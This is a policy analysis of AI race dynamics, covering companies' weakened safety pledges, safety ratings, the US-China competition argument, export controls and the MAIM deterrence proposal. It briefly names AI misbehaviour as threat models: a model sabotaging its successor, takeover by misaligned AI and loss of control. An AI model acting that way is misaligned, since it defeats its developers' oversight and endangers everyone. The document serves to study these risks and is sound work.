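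Companies also differ from the participants. A participant who lost the race was safe from setbacks, while an AGI disaster would hit the losers too. Participants saw every move their rival made, whereas Anthropic can see OpenAI's products and published reports but not most of its internal testing. If people copy recklessness only when they see it, companies may copy less of it. But companies may also assume the worst and copy recklessness that isn't there. How people behave for a £2 prize is also weak evidence of how a board would act with billions of dollars invested, a reputation to lose and employees who can quit. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, funded Han's part of the research.

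### What companies have written about their rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out what safeguards a model needs if it could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company announced that it might adjust these requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

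The clause has some logic, because if anyone can already get dangerous help from a careless company's model, withholding the same help from OpenAI's customers protects few people. This argument works less well for loss of control, because each badly controlled system adds a new danger, however many already exist. And if every developer had such a clause, one careless release could lower standards at all of them, even if each stayed a little above the worst. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. OpenAI admits in the clause that competition could lower its safeguards, but this isn't evidence that it has.

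Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a promise to pause. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, the company had promised in the first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the overall danger depends on several developers, and that if one paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic now publishes recommendations for the whole industry alongside more modest plans for itself, and writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

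Anthropic's remaining promises to delay cover models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and they depend on where its rivals are. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match their precautions, delaying if necessary. If the race is close and at least one rival can't make that argument, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. Models of AI races generally predict the deepest cuts to safety effort in this situation.

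Anthropic also writes that a situation in which a careful developer stops and reckless ones carry on "has not yet arisen". By its own account, then, it gave up the old promise because it expected competition, and no rival had yet forced it to.

Competition may not fully explain why Anthropic weakened its commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thinks it was a mistake to make such specific commitments. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic had reason to drop them even without rivals. A company can also do more testing than before while weakening its promise to stop. The new policy adds requirements that Anthropic publish reports on the risks of its models and, in some cases, submit them to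 outside reviewers.

### Testing times and safety ratings

The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that OpenAI's April 2025 framework came shortly after reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. But time is a poor measure of effort. OpenAI said in the framework announcement that it was improving its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built a growing set of automated tests to keep up, alongside deeper reviews by experts. Automated tests may do in a day what once took a team weeks, but they may also miss unusual behaviour that an expert would have investigated. To judge whether the faster testing was as thorough, an outsider would need to know what tests OpenAI ran on each model and what it found.

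In the same update, OpenAI removed from the framework the risk of models persuading people, for example through political propaganda. It left that risk to rules on how customers may use its products and to investigations of misuse. Fortune reported the complaint that this made testing for disinformation voluntary. OpenAI did not cite rivals as the reason for the change.

Tan points to safety researchers who resigned from leading developers in 2024, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, over concerns that product deadlines were taking precedence over safety. They were in a good position to judge this, but deadlines can come from investors and customers as well as competitors, so a company without rivals could still face them.

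The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, has the latest broad ratings of company practice. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Of the eight companies also graded in December 2025, four got lower grades, three were unchanged and only Meta improved. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparations for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

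The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some cited conditions that depended on competitors. This is the clearest sign of competition in the ratings, though it concerns what companies promise rather than what they do. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, goes further, saying that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

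The grades are only a rough guide to whether safety effort is falling. Between the two editions, the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, one on military use, and xAI stopped answering its survey. The institute acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence, which makes it hard to tell poor practice from poor disclosure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the ratings penalise companies that release their models openly and let customers build in their own controls.

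The ranking also does not isolate the effect of competition. The best grades went to three companies at the front of the race, which fits the prediction that weaker teams cut more corners. But Meta and xAI, which ranked lower, have enough money for safety work, so their leaders' opinions about the danger may matter as much as their place in the race.

A newer index, published on 1 December in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. This helps people choose a model, but a model can score well even if its developer never tested whether it would sabotage its successor.

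### Beating China as an argument for lighter rules

American officials have repeatedly argued that the country needs lighter rules to win the AI race. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The White House titled its July 2025 action plan *Winning the Race* and recommended in it that federal agencies revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In the order, he argued that the United States is racing its adversaries for supremacy and that its companies need freedom from cumbersome regulation to win.

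These statements are good evidence that rivalry with China serves as an argument against regulation, but weaker evidence that the rivalry caused the administration's actions. An administration that dislikes regulation might have done the same without a rival.

The same administration has also restricted American companies. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its new model Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of the model's public release, and later applied similar restrictions to OpenAI's Sol. The department used an export-control directive and cited national security, so fear of a rival may have led to more caution in this case.

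### Restraint and the race to the top

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Fable 5's predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. The institute says Mythos can find and exploit unknown flaws in virtually every major operating system and browser without human guidance, for less than $50 in the cheapest runs. A company that cared only about beating its competitors would probably have sold it to everyone.

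Anthropic's decision to limit who could buy Mythos is evidence against the idea that competition always overrides caution, but it can still fit the models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that is far ahead can be careful and still win. Anthropic may have had such a lead in this kind of work, since the institute calls Mythos's ability unprecedented. Limiting who can buy a model also does not stop its developer from using it to help build the next one. Anthropic may therefore have given up revenue without losing much speed, and by June it had a version with safeguards ready for the public.

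Competition may also raise standards throughout the industry, which Amodei (2026) calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When people turn down other companies to join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell those companies why. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, that his strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

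Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but the history of safety frameworks gives it some support. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI now have them too. GovAI notes that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The Future of Life Institute observes that companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. This legal pressure makes it hard to say how much of the recent improvement came from pressure over hiring and customers.

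Weaker promises have spread as well. OpenAI announced its competitor clause in April 2025, Anthropic made its commitments depend on competitors in February 2026, and by July 2026 the institute counted four companies that had weakened their commitments. The companies may have copied one another or reached the same conclusion separately.

Anthropic's history makes it even harder to imagine the industry without competition. Amodei writes that he and his colleagues founded the company because they thought building AI carefully could reduce the danger from everyone's systems. Without a serious rival, OpenAI would have had less reason to hurry. But there would have been no Anthropic to recruit researchers who cared about safety, and OpenAI might have felt little need to publish a safety framework.

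## The argument for reaching AGI first, premise by premise

The best-known case for racing is *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner does not deny that superintelligence is dangerous. He thinks the danger is a reason for the United States to be well ahead, because a country with a rival close behind cannot afford to slow down and be careful. His case depends on four claims:

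1. China is racing to AGI, or soon will be, and will not stop.
2. Whoever gets there first will gain a large and lasting advantage.
3. A Chinese victory would be worse than the extra risk of an accident that racing brings.
4. The United States can keep its lead and spend part of it on safety.

American policy has since taken up most of this argument. President Trump has declared that "America is going to win" the race, as *Please don't win the AI race* recounts. A commitment to use the lead for safety is harder to find in official policy. Rendall and colleagues write that the administration wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Without a plan for using the lead, the argument does not address the danger that Aschenbrenner himself describes.

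### Whether China is racing

In 2024 Aschenbrenner did not think China was already racing. He expected it to start racing once AI revenue surged and AI began to replace software engineers, because the Chinese Communist Party would then see how much it would lose by falling behind.

The Chinese government's main AI policy, by contrast, emphasises adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched "AI Plus", which aims to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. Its best-known targets are more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. China could meet these targets with models somewhat behind the best. But the policy does not rule out an AGI programme, and wide use of AI would help pay for one.

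Chinese companies have sent mixed signals. Alibaba's chief executive has a roadmap to superintelligence, while in January 2026 other technology leaders played down China's chances of overtaking the United States and pointed to its shortage of compute, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). Neither kind of statement is much evidence by itself, because ambition attracts investors and modesty might persuade Washington to relax its controls.

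Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies the rhetoric of the race, looked at China's public statements, investment and concentration of resources, and found no support for the claim that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and that groups with inside information and an interest in competition have exaggerated foreign threats before.

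Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to other signs that there was no real race when they wrote in 2025. Governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run them. The openness is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company short of compute may give its model away in order to compete. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it had run out of computing capacity. Releasing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own chips.

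Public evidence cannot rule out a secret programme, though Katzke and Futerman think one on the necessary scale would be hard to hide, because its energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements would reveal it. Even if the Chinese government is not racing, a Chinese company could get close to AGI, and the United States would then have a serious competitor.

The claim that China *will not stop* has less support. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that would race no matter what, because they think no such rival exists. If the United States races, China has more reason to believe that it must race too, so the belief in a race can create one. There is some evidence that the United States has not fully committed to racing either. It has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain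 conditions.

Aschenbrenner thinks restraint would not last, because once both governments take superintelligence seriously enough to worry about its safety, they will also realise that a few months' delay could leave them behind for good. The strength of this argument depends on how much the winner would really gain.

### Whether being first would be decisive

Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He expects billions of automated scientists to squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three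 years could then be as decisive as the coalition's, and a few months might be enough if AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome those too, by locating submarines and mobile launchers, sabotaging them with tiny drones, and building enough interceptors to stop whatever was left. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to Kreps and colleagues, disagrees because nobody can test a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. If Fearon is right, a country with superintelligence could be far richer and better armed than China and still be unable to invade it safely. Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can settle this, and compare the attempt to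 gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them, which is a reason to be equally wary of Aschenbrenner's confidence and Fearon's.

Being first may also not be enough to overpower rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of levels. A state at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not a close follower, and followers can stay close by training their models on the leader's outputs (distillation) or by stealing the leader's model. Military strength also requires large numbers of drones and other weapons, and robotics has advanced too slowly for AI to produce them quickly.

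Recursive self-improvement could still turn a one-level lead into a fifteen-level lead before anyone caught up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may happen. They reply that people are most likely to lose control of AI during such rapid change, and that a state that cannot control its AI has no advantage over anyone.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman grant for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive, and try to show that racing is then a mistake. A nuclear-armed rival that is about to become defenceless has a strong reason to attack first. They see only three ways for an American project to avoid a serious risk of war:

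- China might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then China is not racing, and the United States has no need to.
- The project might stay secret, which they consider unlikely on such a scale.
- China might expect to win. But then the race must be very close, and the United States has no time to spare for safety.

This works best against people who are as certain as Aschenbrenner. A government that thinks superintelligence *might* be decisive can be sure enough to spend billions but not to bomb a nuclear power's data centres. Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine a war over something that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. The United States can also want a general technological advantage over China without trying to build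 superintelligence first, a more modest reason to stay ahead that Katzke and Futerman distinguish from racing.

### Whether a Chinese victory would be worse than the added danger

Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence would end this dependence. Robots could enforce one leader's will without risk of mutiny, AI could monitor every citizen for dissent, and the regime might last forever. He admits that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party would do with such power and that it might leave other countries alone, but he does not want to rely on that.

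Katzke and Futerman object that an American victory could also end democracy. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, and a coup would be much easier. Racing makes this worse because the work has to be fast and secret, without public input. The objection narrows the difference between an American and a Chinese victory but does not remove it, because the United States has elections and independent courts, which might expose or delay an attempt to seize power. The case for racing depends on the remaining difference being large enough to justify the extra risk.

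Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include four dangers in that risk besides a takeover by misaligned AI: a group using an obedient AGI to dominate the world, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual, unintended transfer of power to AI systems. Better alignment would directly solve only the takeover problem. Addressing the other dangers requires laws, international agreements and institutional changes, which take time even when AI helps with the drafting.

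One argument for speed is that it helps safety research. Researchers can learn more from a powerful system than from speculating about one, and AI can do some of the research itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models, so they will have learned less by the time AI reaches any given level. A developer could make up some of the loss by assigning more AI systems to safety, but a developer in a close race has good reason to use them to get ahead instead.

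Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when states have to guess what their rivals can do and may guess wrong. A faster and more transparent race would shorten that period. But racing states have strong reasons for secrecy, so the race may well become faster without becoming more transparent.

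### An example with invented numbers

Nobody knows the real odds, but invented ones can show how the trade-off works. Suppose the United States values a safe American victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe Chinese victory at *v*, somewhere between the two.

| | Risk of disaster | US chance of winning if there is no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **Both race** | 20% | 70% |
| **Only the US holds back** | 15% | 30% |
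| **Both hold back** | 5% | 50% |

If both race, they avoid disaster 80 per cent of the time. The United States then has a 70 per cent chance of getting 1 and a 30 per cent chance of getting *v*, so it can expect 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3*v*). The same calculation for each case gives these scores:

| Value of a Chinese victory | Both race | Only the US holds back | Both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***v* = 0.5** | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
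| ***v* = 0.9** | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

When *v* is 0.5, the United States should race if China is going to race anyway, although ideally both would hold back. When *v* is 0.9, the United States does slightly better by holding back, even if China races. The better choice changes at about 0.86, so with these odds a person can favour racing without thinking a Chinese victory would be anything like a catastrophe. However, the result is sensitive to how much danger racing adds. If the risk when both race were 35 per cent instead of 20, holding back alone would be just as good as racing at *v* = 0.5.

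The calculation changes again if American restraint can influence China. Suppose that China will certainly race if the United States does, but might hold back otherwise. At *v* = 0.5, the United States should hold back if it sees more than an 80 per cent chance that China will follow. At *v* = 0.7, a 42 per cent chance is enough.

An agreement also has to withstand the temptation to cheat. Suppose that by racing while China held back, the United States would have a 90 per cent chance of winning and a 15 per cent risk of disaster. At *v* = 0.5, cheating would score 0.81 and mutual restraint 0.71, so the United States would want to cheat. At *v* = 0.9, cheating would score only 0.84, compared with 0.90 for keeping the agreement. The United States is in a prisoner's dilemma when *v* is between about 0.36 and 0.74, and in a stag hunt from there to 0.86. In this model, the game depends on how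 bad defeat would be, because under restraint both sides continue more slowly and one of them still wins. That made no difference in the simpler model behind *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, where restraint meant that nobody built superintelligence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument has a similar limit. They start from a prisoner's dilemma, then lower the payoffs for racing because it is dangerous and being first may not be decisive. If the rival holds back, a state now gets 3 whether it races or holds back, so it gains nothing by cheating. If the rival races, the state still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Their case against racing therefore depends heavily on whether a state can change what its rival does.

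### How far ahead the United States is

Aschenbrenner considers two years a healthy lead and thinks two months would leave no margin for safety. The lead over China in publicly available models is much closer to two months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each leading open-weight model as the time since a public closed model first reached the same benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights were released a month earlier, and the lag grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

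Some other estimates are larger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap between open and closed models since January 2026 at four months. The estimate also depends on which models are compared. In the discussion of *How far behind are open models?* (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro is about five months behind when matched with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but eight or nine months behind when matched with xAI's Grok 4. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The gap that matters in a race to AGI is the one between companies' best internal systems, and outsiders cannot measure it.

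The gap in compute is much wider. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Using satellite images and public documents, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that the site has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least early 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and projects 141,000 by early 2028.

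Aschenbrenner expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, which would favour China because it builds power plants so quickly. China does have this advantage, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) says it could help narrow the gap. So far, however, China has had more trouble getting chips than powering them.

### What export controls have done

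Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia in chip performance and efficiency to American export controls. Huawei also makes far fewer chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that its total output of computing power is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because the controls restrict its most important ways of growing.

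Smuggling would not easily close that gap. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, which Chinese factories are only beginning to make in quantity. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would still produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, because its chips also deliver less computing power from the same amount of memory. Software is another obstacle. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

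The controls have been much less successful at holding back Chinese models. Parekh (2026), in *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, identifies three ways round them: smuggling Nvidia chips into China, renting them in data centres abroad, and distilling American models. Renting may matter most. ServerNews (2026), in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets round US sanctions through the cloud"), cites a *South China Morning Post* report that China can remotely use foreign chips equivalent to about a million H100s this year, and that this will rise to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This year's figure is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger, so counting only data centres on Chinese soil greatly exaggerates the American advantage.

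In November 2026 the US government and American AI companies moved to block all three routes at once, as Parekh describes. If Chinese models fall further behind over the next year, that will suggest they depended on American chips and models. If they don't, Chinese developers can probably manage with less access than the controls' supporters think. The result will also depend on enforcement and on how many chips Washington allows to be sold to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

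Export controls also give China a reason to become self-sufficient. Huawei is now central to its AI industry, and the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. The controls may also help convince Beijing that it is in a race, because slowing a competitor is something a racing state does. Supporters of the controls can answer that a China short of chips is less able to race, whatever it believes.

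### Whether a lead can buy safety

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to "cash in" part of its lead, for instance by stopping for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems are safe. A 93-day lead would be too short for that. The actual lead may be longer, and America's advantage in chips could extend it quickly once AI systems do most of the research, because the side with more compute can run more of them. A longer lead would help his case if the leader actually stopped.

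However, no single American company can use the national lead over China for safety on its own. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 55 when it appeared in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both had 53. If Anthropic had stopped for six months, it would have given up its lead over OpenAI and Google as well as over Moonshot. To use the national lead for safety, the American companies would have to slow down together, or the government would have to make them.

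Theft could also erase the lead. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that Chinese spies could easily get into American AI companies, and wanted the companies to tighten their security drastically. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place the companies at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five would stop a determined state, and doubt that they can reach four or five within months. Katzke and Futerman warn that the isolation and surveillance that come with extreme security could drive away talented researchers, and that concentrating the work in a few places would make it easier to destroy in a single attack. They also argue that if spying works, China keeps up, and if security stops it, China has more reason to use force.

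Aschenbrenner's answer is to offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China would accept limits on superintelligence, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs. He hopes this would prevent a last-ditch attack. But China would have to trust a promise that the United States would soon be strong enough to break, and a larger American lead would make that promise harder to believe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war particularly plausible when a state cannot credibly commit itself not to use AGI for domination.

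## Deterring a rival's AGI project by threatening to disable it

A country that fears a rival's superintelligence could try to build its own first, negotiate, or threaten to disable the rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence built on such threats, called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. Under MAIM, each power can continue less threatening AI development but does not rush to build superintelligence, because it expects the others to disable the project before it succeeds.

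A rival has reason to intervene if it expects the project to succeed, because the owner may then be able to dominate everyone else, and also if it expects the owner to lose control, because that would endanger everyone. Hendrycks and Schmidt predicted in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that MAIM would become "the default regime". They also advised governments to make it more stable, but a critic can accept the prediction and reject the advice.

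### How it differs from nuclear deterrence and preventive war

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power deters attack because it could survive one and destroy the attacker in return. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has attacked anyone, because the rival is building AI that could make resistance impossible. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

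Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens a rival with harm that would outweigh the benefits of an action even if it succeeded, from deterrence by denial, which convinces the rival that the action will fail. Threatening nuclear retaliation is deterrence by punishment. MAIM relies mainly on denial, although its later stages could include punishment through attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

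In a preventive war, a state attacks because it expects its rival to become too strong later. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist and a contributor to Kreps and colleagues, defines preventive attacks broadly enough to include cyberattacks meant to weaken an adversary before a possible conflict. Carrying out a MAIM threat would therefore be a preventive attack. But the threat is aimed first at the project, and it is conditional, so the rival can avoid an attack by holding back. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

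### Whether a rival could see the dash in time

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold says he thinks the two sides would struggle to observe each other well enough for deterrence to work. A state could miss a rival's dash for superintelligence and end up dominated, or mistake ordinary activity for a dash and attack without cause. For example, if China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, Washington might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Each government would know that the other could make this mistake, which would give it a reason to strike first.

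MAIM also depends on timing, and works best if the advance takes months to years. Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, that a very sudden advance could take China by surprise, while a slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have the step from fully automated AI research to superintelligence taking months to years, and that security at most AI companies is lax enough for capable states to find out what the companies are doing. Arnold is less confident that spies could keep up with a sudden breakthrough.

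Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair answer to the objection that MAIM creates the problem, but it doesn't show that MAIM would work. Threatening to attack whoever gets close to superintelligence gives both sides another reason to hide their progress.

One proposed solution is to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this is circular. The threat is credible only if a state can tell when its rival has gone too far, and it needs inspections to tell. The state could instead threaten other valuable targets until the rival let inspectors in, but MIRI thinks states would have reason to resist such blackmail.

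### Whether an attack could stop the project

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a powerful state can easily disrupt frontier AI. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres so big and hot that they are hard to put underground. The supply chains for the best chips are also fragile. Protecting the data centres and supply chains would take time and money that a developer needs for the race.

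MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, American and Chinese players have often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides carried on more slowly. The sample is small, but MIRI has yet to see an exercise in which sabotage or even military strikes halted AI development. Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, doubts that either country could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. He writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that an attacker would have to hit hundreds of targets.

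A simple calculation shows why reliability matters. Let *W* be the value of winning, *q* the chance that the project survives sabotage, and *C* what the state loses if the project doesn't survive, including its data centres and the danger of a wider war. If holding back is worth zero, a dash is worth

*qW* − (1 − *q*)*C*.

The threat deters only if *C* is greater than *qW*/(1 − *q*). If sabotage works 90 per cent of the time, the loss from being caught must be more than a ninth of the value of winning. If it works 70 per cent of the time, the loss must be more than three-sevenths of that value. A state that expects to dominate the world would therefore risk very large losses for a modest chance of success. MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on wider punishment, which carries a higher risk of war, although cautious leaders might still refuse the gamble.

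Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had argued earlier that halting a project is about as bad for a state as having it sabotaged, because it loses the programme either way. This overstates the similarity, since a state that halts its own project keeps its data centres and can use them for other AI work. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a rival that will not stop, because it can push the rival towards less dangerous research methods and force it to divert resources to protection. They hope to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can set up a more stable arrangement.

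### Whether the rival would believe the threat

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the think tank IAPS argue that a rival could deter the sabotage itself. The 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. A missile attack on a data centre would be even more dangerous, and most people today regard training AI as legitimate and bombing the computers as outrageous.

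The threat also depends on whether leaders think defeat in the race would be catastrophic. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, and then copy the technology and put it to better use. In that case sabotage would be counterproductive and spying would make more sense. If James Fearon is right that AGI will not overcome nuclear deterrence, China has less to fear from coming second. But Mueller stresses that leaders will act on their beliefs about AGI, whether or not those beliefs are right.

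Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also recommend starting with limited measures and escalating gradually, to show that the state is serious before anyone fires a missile. They argue that MAIM can work even if the victim doesn't know who attacked it, because a developer that expects sabotage from somebody already has a reason to hold back. But they also want states to use early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A rival that cannot identify the attacker, or takes the damage for an accident, may not recognize the warning.

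### Whether both sides would know where the line is

AI capabilities improve in small steps, unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney think a state could keep advancing without ever taking a step big enough to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation. MIRI objects that this is very late to intervene and that developers will approach the line gradually. Some engineers at Anthropic have already stopped writing their own code, which is a step towards it. An earlier line would also be hard to draw, because training a model to program better usually makes it better at AI research too, and developers can improve a model considerably after its main training.

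Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require an exact line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how devastating it would have to be. But everyone would notice if the power grid went down, whereas with AI a state may be unsure both where the line is and whether its rival has crossed it. The example also supports Wildeford and Delaney, because if a vague American threat protects the power grid, a similar threat could protect American data centres from the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

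MIRI would draw the line for deterrence earlier, at things that are easier to monitor, such as advanced chip-making or large concentrations of compute. This would make deterrence more practical but would also hold back more of the AI that is useful, so governments would have to give up more before they saw any immediate danger.

### Whether escalation would stay limited

Mazarr and his colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively and may start a war over ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, without cooperative measures, rational states would escalate anyway if someone raced to superintelligence. They think agreed stages of escalation and regular talks would make the process less chaotic.

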